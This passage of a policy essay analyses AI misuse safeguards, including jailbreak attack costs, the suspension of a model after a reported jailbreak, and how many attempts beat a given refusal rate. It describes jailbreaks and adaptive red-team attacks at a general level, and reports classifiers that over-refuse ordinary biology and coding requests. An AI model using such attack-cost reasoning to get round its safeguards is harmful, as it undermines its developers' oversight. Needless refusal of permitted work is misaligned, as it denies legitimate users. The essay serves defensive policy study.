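Such tasks now include some serious attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 compromised six recent releases of the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model could carry out the attack with about $1,000 of computing. An attacker who wants this kind of exploit therefore has no reason to spend more than about $1,000 on breaking Fable 5, which is far below FAR.AI's floor. If GLM-5.3 can't find previously unknown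 flaws in well-defended systems, an attacker who needs them would have reason to spend much more.

### Whether attackers really switch

The ceiling matters only if attackers look for the cheapest route. The best-known evidence that they do comes from hijackings. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, economists who study terrorism, examined quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). Their statistical model predicted the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, plus a term that switched on when a new policy began:

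*xᵢ*(*t*) = effect of past attacks of all types + *cᵢz*(*t*) + random error

Here *xᵢ*(*t*) is the number of attacks of type *i* in quarter *t*, and *z*(*t*) is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *cᵢ* estimates how many more or fewer attacks of that type followed the policy. When American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, *cᵢ* was negative for hijackings but positive for other kinds of hostage-taking and for assassinations. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations of officials outside the embassies rose.

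Hijackings of American aircraft fell sharply, to 11 between 1973 and 1976. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more in that period if screening had not been mandatory and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level.

The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for the fall in hijackings. Metal detectors were introduced everywhere at once, so the estimates could also reflect anything else that changed in early 1973, such as the agreement between the United States and Cuba. A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found only seven reasonably rigorous evaluations of counter-terrorism policies. Several of the seven were by Enders, Sandler and their colleagues, so they provide little independent confirmation. In 2005 Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero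 separated hijackers by motive and found that tighter security deterred those with ordinary criminal or personal motives but had no clear effect on terrorists. If so, some of the terrorists who Enders and Sandler thought had switched to other kinds of attack may never have been deterred from hijacking.

Switching between AI models should be easier than switching between kinds of attack. A group that gives up hijacking for kidnapping needs new plans and may not get what it wanted, such as a flight to another country. If Claude refuses a question, the user can ask another model within a minute. The platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 switched models in much the same way, and former Boko Haram members described using models from six companies.

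But attackers don't always take the cheapest route. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code even though they presumably had other tools, perhaps because it was better or more familiar. A novice may not know that a cheaper route exists, and may give up after a few refusals. The minimum cost therefore applies to a well-informed attacker, and a safeguard that costs more than the ceiling to bypass may still stop some of the others.

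The metal detectors reduced hijackings partly because every American airport had to use them. If only one airline had screened its passengers, hijackers could have flown with another.

### Buying time

If open models catch up within months, a high attack cost on the best closed model cannot keep a dangerous ability from attackers for long. Developing a model with a given level of ability also gets cheaper every year, so more organisations can do it. AISI replies that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers cannot yet easily use it.

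Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, states the idea most fully in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that trying to keep a fixed ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would fail, and would require ever more intrusive surveillance as the necessary computing shrank to what fits in a home computer. But a delay is achievable, and its value depends on how defenders use it.

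Suppose misuse of an ability would cause 1,000 deaths a year in an unprepared society and 200 in a prepared one, and preparing takes 12 months. With strong safeguards, attackers get the ability only when an open model catches up six months later.

| Situation | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Rest of five years | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards; preparation starts at once | 500 | 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,800 |
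| Safeguards; preparation starts when the ability spreads | 0 | 500 | 500 | 700 | 1,700 |
| Safeguards; preparation starts at once | 0 | 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,300 |

The same safeguards save 500 lives if defenders start work immediately and 100 if they wait until the ability has spread. Twelve months of delay would save 1,000 if defenders started immediately, since they would be ready in time.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve security, building the best models into widely used defensive software and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks faster. Toner, who is not a specialist in either field, offers these as examples. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced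 AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

This approach has already been tried once. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before releasing any similar model to the public. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3, which was also good at building exploits, arrived about four months later. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and the Firefox experiment showed that publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime. Defenders therefore have to include the time users take to install fixes in their preparation time.

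Biology is likely to need longer than software, because a software company can send out a fix in days, while new vaccines and stockpiles take years. If preparation takes three years and the buffer lasts six months, society is unprepared for the remaining two and a half years, however strong the safeguards are. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together, and proposes two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay open releases, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities would let defenders start preparing before the first capable model exists.

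### Why developers need a common minimum

The buffer lasts only until the first sufficiently capable model, open or closed, becomes cheap to break. In FAR.AI's cyber tests, Grok had the lowest modelled cost of the four models, at $206. Raising it to Fable 5's floor of $14,200 would multiply the lowest cost by about 69 at most, and only if Gemini's cost rose to the same level. Raising Fable 5's cost by the same factor, to almost $1 million, would leave the lowest cost at $206.

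No single company has much reason to make that improvement. Better safeguards cost money and block some legitimate customers, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Each company with a weak model can also correctly argue that fixing it would leave attackers with an equally cheap route through another company's model. If every company reasons this way, the minimum attack cost never rises. A shared standard solves this problem because every company bears the cost and the cheap routes close at the same time.

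FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It relies only on defences that at least one major developer already runs in its products, so a company can't easily argue that they are impractical. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in their own purchases, but says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. The developer of the most capable model would still need to do more, because that model offers the largest gain over the alternatives and attackers will pay the most to break it.

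A common standard works less well for open-weight models, because developers can't control other people's copies. Developers can only withhold the weights or weaken the dangerous ability before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Unless the standard also covers this release decision, it raises the minimum attack cost only until an open model with the same ability appears.

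## Setting a required cost for each class of attacker

A common standard needs to set a minimum attack cost, and nobody has agreed on one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government and the European Union have all published rules or guidance on misuse, but none of them specifies a minimum, in dollars or hours, that safeguards must reach.

### What developers and governments require

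Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The table lists Anthropic's thresholds from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | Attacker it names | What safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Individuals and fairly small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
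| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Even this team is unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Anthropic: automated research | Any user, including those backed by top-tier states | The same, for every user |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | A novice with a basic relevant background, making a known threat | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised before release |
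| OpenAI: Critical, biological and chemical | An expert making a new threat, or nobody, if the model can do all the work | The same, and during development too |
| OpenAI: High and Critical, cyber | None | As for the biological and chemical levels |

The right-hand column gives Anthropic's recommendations for all developers, but Anthropic commits to less itself. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone because the overall risk also depends on its competitors. Against the well-funded team, it plans to extend the protections it already uses against novices to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying routes to a new weapon. The policy has no cyber threshold.

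Anthropic's plan for novice attackers comes closest to setting a numerical requirement. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. In a public contest in February 2025, attackers found one universal jailbreak for an early version of those classifiers in about 3,700 hours, so that figure could serve as a rough minimum. But Anthropic doesn't express its promise in hours, and an estimate based on one success is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 660 to more than 100,000 hours per universal jailbreak.

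The policy used to be more specific. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version defined the protections required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic now considers such requirements too rigid and calls for a "strong argument" instead. It admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is, and for its own models, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

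OpenAI comes closer to using attack cost. For each safeguard, its staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach. One measure OpenAI suggests is red-team "success per resources", and it suggests the same measure for testers who try to create accounts unnoticed, but it gives no number for either. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, recommends whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the company's leaders decide. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that, without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

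The same post points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. The framework said only that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cyber. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks because of this evidence and a security incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

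A model is rated Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra qualified, and that its safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using it for such exploits or attacks. It released the model two days later, having judged the risk sufficiently minimised. OpenAI did not say how much effort the safeguards must withstand or from which attackers, so the requirement as written covers everyone from amateurs to intelligence services.

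OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This fits the argument that a cheaper route limits how high an attack cost is useful, but the requirement to stay more protective keeps two companies from taking turns weakening their safeguards.

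Google DeepMind requires a safety case that its own governance body finds adequate. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework did include a numerical threshold for cyber, which a model crossed if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The factor of ten measures how much the model helps an attacker, so a developer would still have to decide how much it should cost an attacker to obtain that help.

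Governments have mostly let developers decide how much an attack should cost. In its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, also from February 2025, AISI asks developers to state which outcomes they want to prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then to gather evidence and justify why that evidence is enough. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets these duties, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. A regulator who wanted to know how robust the safeguards need to be would therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own judgement.

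### Two published scales

In FAR.AI's leaderboard report, Timm and colleagues rate a model's safeguards as weak if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500 to find, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. They don't base these thresholds on what any attacker could afford. An attacker with $30,000, the most a novice has in the example safety case, would almost certainly break a safeguard at the bottom of the strong band. If the search consists of many cheap, independent attempts and costs $5,000 on average, a $30,000 budget gives a 99.8% chance of success.

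The bands also depend on how carefully the attacker spends. An attacker who gives each attack eight quick tests before paying for a full check faces a cost of $581 against Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber safeguards, which makes them moderate. Skipping the quick tests raises the cost to $6,200, which makes the safeguards strong. It also moves Grok 4.5 from weak to moderate in four domains. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol count as strong because of the $14,200 floor. If the floor for a thrifty attacker is about $1,100, as calculated earlier, the test shows only that they are at least moderate.

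Timm and colleagues call the level of robustness that models need "a complex question", because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They say that answering it takes a full safety case, and they don't present the bands as a definition of safety. Their less demanding Minimal Standard is that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties.

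Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published after Fable 5 returned to general use, grades a jailbreak that somebody has already found. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
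- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

These correspond roughly to terms in the payoff condition. Capability gain is the uplift, and breadth affects how many times an attacker can use the jailbreak. Discoverability falls as the cost of the search rises, so a public jailbreak gets the maximum score and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero. But the scale adds the scores, while the payoff condition multiplies its terms, so a jailbreak that almost nobody could find loses points on only one axis and can still score well on the others. Capability gain is the exception, because a zero there makes the jailbreak CJS-0. In other cases reviewers can raise the level, for instance if there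 is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find it that month would have been serious, because no other tool could have given attackers that ability. A jailbreak with the same result today scores CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

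A required attack cost should fall for the same reason. Once free scanners find a flaw, a safeguard that blocks searches for it only inconveniences defenders. Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many other models can find, but it still blocks a large share of those requests as a safety margin. Each time a capable open model appears, some blocked requests should become allowed.

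### Required costs for five kinds of attacker

Neither scale includes the attacker's budget, so neither can tell a developer what cost to aim for. A rough target is still possible for each class of attacker. For attackers limited by their budget, it has to allow for luck. If the search is a series of cheap, independent attempts, the average cost has to be

required cost = *B* ÷ −ln(1 − *r*)

where *B* is the budget and *r* is the highest acceptable chance that someone who spends all of it gets through. With *r* at 10%, the average cost must be about 9.5 times the budget.

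The required cost for a profit-seeking criminal group is its willingness to pay, with no such multiplier, because the group compares the average cost of the search with what it expects to earn. Failed attempts don't change the decision, because the expected cost of continuing a search like this stays the same however many have failed.

The assumptions in this table are illustrative. An attacker can search by machine, which takes money, or by hand, which takes time, so a safeguard has to make machine search too expensive and manual search too slow.

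| Attacker | Deciding test | Assumptions | Average cost required | Whether measured costs reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Budget | $30,000 and nine months of full-time work (1,560 hours) | $285,000 and 14,800 hours | Not shown: the best results are a $14,200 floor and one jailbreak in 3,700 hours |
| Small group | Budget | $50,000 and three people for nine months (4,680 hours) | $475,000 and 44,400 hours | Not shown, for the same reason |
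| Ransomware crew | Payoff | Ten victims before the jailbreak stops working; the model adds $200,000 of expected income and $50,000 of arrest risk for each | $1.5 million | No for GPT-5.5, which took six expert hours ($1,200); not shown for later models |
| Rich sect | Budget | $7 million, a tenth of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on sarin | $66 million | Not shown: the costliest published search used about $1 million of computing |
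| State | Cheaper route | Stealing the model's weights costs $10 million | $10 million, above which the state steals the weights | Not shown |

No published measurement meets the requirement for any class of attacker, though the lone individual comes closest. Someone with 1,560 hours (about nine months of full-time work) and the skill of the average participant in Anthropic's contest would have about a 34% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. That falls to 10% if novices take four times as long as people who volunteer for jailbreaking contests, which is plausible. These estimates overstate the danger in one respect, because spending all nine months on a jailbreak leaves no time to build a weapon. But they don't account for an attacker as talented as the contest's winner.

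The figure for the crew is an upper limit, since it ignores cheaper models that the crew could switch to.

Changing one assumption tenfold changes most of the answers about tenfold, but two of them disappear.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Required cost before | Required cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual's money | $30,000 | $3,000 | $285,000 | $28,500 |
| Acceptable chance that the individual gets through | 10% | 1% | $285,000 | $3 million |
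| Crew's victims before the jailbreak stops working | 10 | 1 | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| Crew's uplift per victim | 10 points | 1 point | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| Crew's added chance of arrest per victim | 1% | 10% | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| State's cost of stealing the weights | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |

The acceptable chance of success depends on how many people try. If ten lone attackers a year each spend everything they have, a 10% chance lets one through on average. If there are 100 and the developer still wants to allow only one, the chance must fall to 1% and the required cost rises to $3 million. Few developers have a good estimate of how many people will try, so that estimate is a large source of error even before anyone measures the safeguard.

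In both rows that end in "Nothing", the crew gives up because the extra risk of arrest outweighs the extra income, whatever the jailbreak costs. With a 10% chance of arrest, each victim adds $500,000 of risk and only $200,000 of income. Catching one offender in ten would deter extortion as much as adding $1.5 million to the attack cost, but it would do much less to deter a would-be mass murderer.

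### Designing for novices

Given numbers like these, developers usually design misuse safeguards against novices and rely on security for the model's weights, intelligence work and the threat of punishment to stop states. Anthropic's first threshold, OpenAI's High threshold for biology and the example safety case all start from a person with little training.

There is a good case for this, because novices are numerous and have the most to gain from a model. In a note to the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic explained that its concern at this threshold was many people getting access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft of the weights is, so Anthropic did not require its security to stop the few employees who could steal them.

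Novices are also the attackers that safeguards are most likely to stop. The required cost for a lone individual is about 20 times FAR.AI's floor, and for a rich sect it is more than 4,000 times the floor. A developer that tightened its classifiers to reach the higher figure would probably block many ordinary biology requests before getting there.

Other defences work better against large organisations than against individuals. Governments can threaten to retaliate against another state's territory, trade or leaders. A big weapons programme needs staff and buildings that intelligence agencies can watch. Someone working alone may do nothing the police could notice except send requests to the model.

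The main objection is that a few capable groups may cause most of the expected harm. In the earlier example, 100 lone attackers with an unlocked model would together cause 1,000 expected deaths, and the model would add 10,000 more by helping one well-funded group. Suppose each lone attacker has $30,000, the group has $7 million, and breaking the safeguards costs $14,200 on average. Most of the lone attackers would break them, and the group almost certainly would too, so the model would add about 10,880 expected deaths.

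| Average attack cost | Deaths added through individuals | Deaths added through the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,200 | 880 | 10,000 | 10,880 |
| $285,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| $10 million | 3 | 5,030 | 5,033 |

Meeting the target for novices prevents 7% of the deaths. A cost of $10 million, still far below the requirement for a rich sect, prevents more than half. But if the model adds only 500 expected deaths through the sect, because the sect has its own experts, meeting the target for novices prevents 57% and is the right place to start.

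The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much models help people who are already capable. The case for designing around novices was stronger when models knew less than specialists. Anthropic's second threshold describes a model that can substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes one that helps an expert create a new threat. A developer whose model reaches either threshold can no longer assume that the uplift goes mostly to novices. OpenAI concluded that Astra had already reached the equivalent threshold in cyber.

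The other defences also have gaps. Securing a model's weights does not stop a state from opening an account and using the model, as Chinese state-sponsored hackers did with Claude Code. Intelligence agencies can miss very large programmes. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons effort only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Japanese police did not stop Aum in the nine months between its two sarin attacks.

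A rich sect falls between the two kinds of defence, because it can outspend any lone attacker and may not fear retaliation.

Developers can try to stop such a group by restricting some users more than others instead of raising the attack cost for everyone. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. These measures depend on recognising dangerous users. Aum ran a chain of computer shops, employed qualified scientists and was a legally registered religious organisation, so it might well have passed an identity check.

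## Choosing between a high cost and almost no successful attacks

Requiring a minimum attack cost means accepting that a few attackers will get through. A stricter standard would allow almost no successful attacks, however much they cost. The US government came close to imposing that standard in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak.

### The suspension of Fable 5

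Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

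*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about this, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not, and the Commerce Department then ordered it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

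David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the fullest public statement of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be considered minor.

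Officials may have had other reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had reportedly wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic kept giving more organisations access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

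Anthropic made the same point on the day of the order. It suspected that no company can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it aimed to make every jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the successful ones. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop almost all new model releases.

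Anthropic also disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak took little effort but gave an attacker almost no extra capability.

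Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, agreed after reviewing Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes her view that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need models to both find and repair flaws, and a model can't repair a flaw it hasn't found. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

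Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. That makes sense if nobody yet knows how far a bypass reaches, since customers can recover from a few lost days more easily than a bank can from a major intrusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself: if other public models can do as much, Anthropic exaggerated when it called Mythos too dangerous to release, and if they can't, it has not explained why it released the model.

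Anthropic can answer that the jailbreak reached only ordinary abilities, not the ones that make Mythos dangerous. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi repeats a good reply, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the problem is that the bear got out. Thezvi thinks nothing escaped in this case, and proposes testing whether someone using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 can exploit a real, unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Success would show the officials were right to worry. Thezvi also thought Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case, mainly because defying the White House was unwise.

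Critics objected more to the procedure than to the worry behind it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the government had published no threshold for the model to cross and allowed no independent review. The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rules cover the release of a technology, but a customer who gets an answer from Fable 5 never sees the model's weights or code.

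The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

The government accepted an imperfect fix because a patient attacker can beat even a 99% refusal rate. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

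### How small a success rate has to be

The table uses the earlier formula for the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, with much smaller success rates *s*.

| Success rate per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
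| One in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |

With a 99.9% refusal rate, an attacker still succeeds once every 1,000 attempts on average. At ten cents an attempt, each success costs an average of $100. For that average to reach $1 million at the same price per attempt, only one attempt in 10 million can succeed.

Even if each attempt has only a one in 10 million chance of success, an attack is likely to succeed when enough people try. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each spend $1,000 on 10,000 attempts. Each amateur has only a 0.1% chance of success, but together they make 10 million attempts, and there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Attack cost is measured for a single attacker, so it doesn't show whether a safeguard meets a near-zero standard against all of them. To keep the chance of any success in those 10 million attempts down to 1%, the developer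 would need to reduce the success rate to one in a billion per attempt.

Proving such a rate is also expensive. A tester needs about 30 million failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10 million succeeds, according to the rule FAR.AI used for its price floor. At ten cents per attempt, that costs $3 million. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on its newer constitutional classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If we treat those attempts as independent, they show only that the success rate is below about one in 66,000.

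### Why real attempts are not independent

Some requests are much easier to get past a model's safeguards than others. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what this does to repeated attempts. Suppose each request has its own probability *P* of getting a safe answer on any one try. The chance that *k* tries all get safe answers is then the average of *P*^*k* over all requests, and for large *k* it is roughly

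*C* × *k*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μk*)

*C* is a constant, and *ν* is larger when very safe requests are rarer. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero, and the chance that a request still holds falls slowly as tries increase. For example, if *ν* is 0.5 and 50% of all requests still hold after 100 tries, 5% would still hold after 10,000. If every request were equally easy to break, practically none would still hold after 10,000 tries.

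Under a strong enough attack, the model has some minimum chance of failing on even the safest requests, so *μ* is above zero. Its protection then falls exponentially as the attack is repeated, much as the simple formula predicts. Halder and colleagues found this faster decline in a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the slow pattern. The simple formula can therefore exaggerate what an attacker gains by repeating the same attack on a well-defended model.

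It can also badly underestimate an attacker who learns. Suppose the first attempt has a one in 10 million chance of success, and that chance doubles every 100 attempts as the attacker improves. The attacker will probably succeed within 1,700 attempts, for about $170 instead of $1 million. The doubling rate is invented, but nearly all skilled red-teamers use each failure to improve the next attempt.

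A low score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak. Before the release of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's outside testers gave it single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. Yet UK AISI had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions, and Amazon's researchers had a jailbreak within two days of the release. A fixed test measures how many known attacks work, but developers can train against those attacks, and a real attacker can look for a different one.

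Tests are more informative when the attacker can adapt. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, although most of the tasks were much simpler than real attacks. Even a test like this measures only that attacker's success rate, and a better attacker may already exist.

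### The case for near-zero

A high attack cost does little to stop a rich sect or a state that is determined to succeed. If such a group needs the model's help, the developer has to make success nearly impossible for it.

Some harms also need only one successful attack. An extortion gang has to use its jailbreak again for every victim, so patching it can still protect later victims. But someone who extracts a workable design for a new pathogen can copy and share it even after the jailbreak is patched.

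Anthropic came close to accepting this argument for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research and that biological misuse could be catastrophic. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

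A classifier that blocks a whole subject doesn't have to judge the user's intent. An attacker then has far fewer ways to get through by posing as an honest researcher, but the classifier also blocks nearly all honest researchers. So in the same week that Anthropic rejected a near-zero standard for a narrow cyber jailbreak, it was applying something close to that standard in biology.

### What the false positives cost

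If a model receives a billion harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it blocks a million harmless requests. Dangerous requests are rare, so the false positives far outnumber them. If the model also receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day and the classifier catches 99% of them, only about one in 100 blocked requests is dangerous.

Classifiers with a narrow target can keep refusals of ordinary requests low. The constitutional classifiers that Anthropic opened to public attack in 2025 raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and their 2026 successor refused 0.05% of it. On a billion ordinary requests, that would be 3.8 million extra refusals for the 2025 classifiers and 500,000 refusals in total for the successor.

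Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of requests, and they intervened in just under 5% of sessions at launch, including requests they were right to block. The share was higher on tests of useful work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to the weaker model when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5. Another firm, Vals AI, found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

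The pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. The samples are small, but the results fit Anthropic's description of a deliberately broad filter.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, was a minor one of this kind.

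A rule that treats every bypass as a failure would therefore punish developers for keeping a wide safety margin. The more harmless requests a company blocks, the more chances testers have to get past a block, so the company could improve its record by allowing those requests. The rule would also discourage companies from reporting the bypasses they find. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who similarly feared that the order would make AI companies less open with the government.

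Defenders bear much of the burden of strict safeguards in cybersecurity. The classifier that ended the suspension flags more harmless requests during routine coding, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so users lose only the difference between the two models. That difference may not matter for simple bugs, but it does for subtle flaws that only the better model can find.

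Better classifiers can interrupt less legitimate work. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology interventions by about 85%. It checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. In cyber, Anthropic then went further and changed what it forbids. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new model may search for software flaws but not build exploits for them, and that programmers should see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Less than three months after the shutdown, customers were allowed to do most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do.

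### Restricting access

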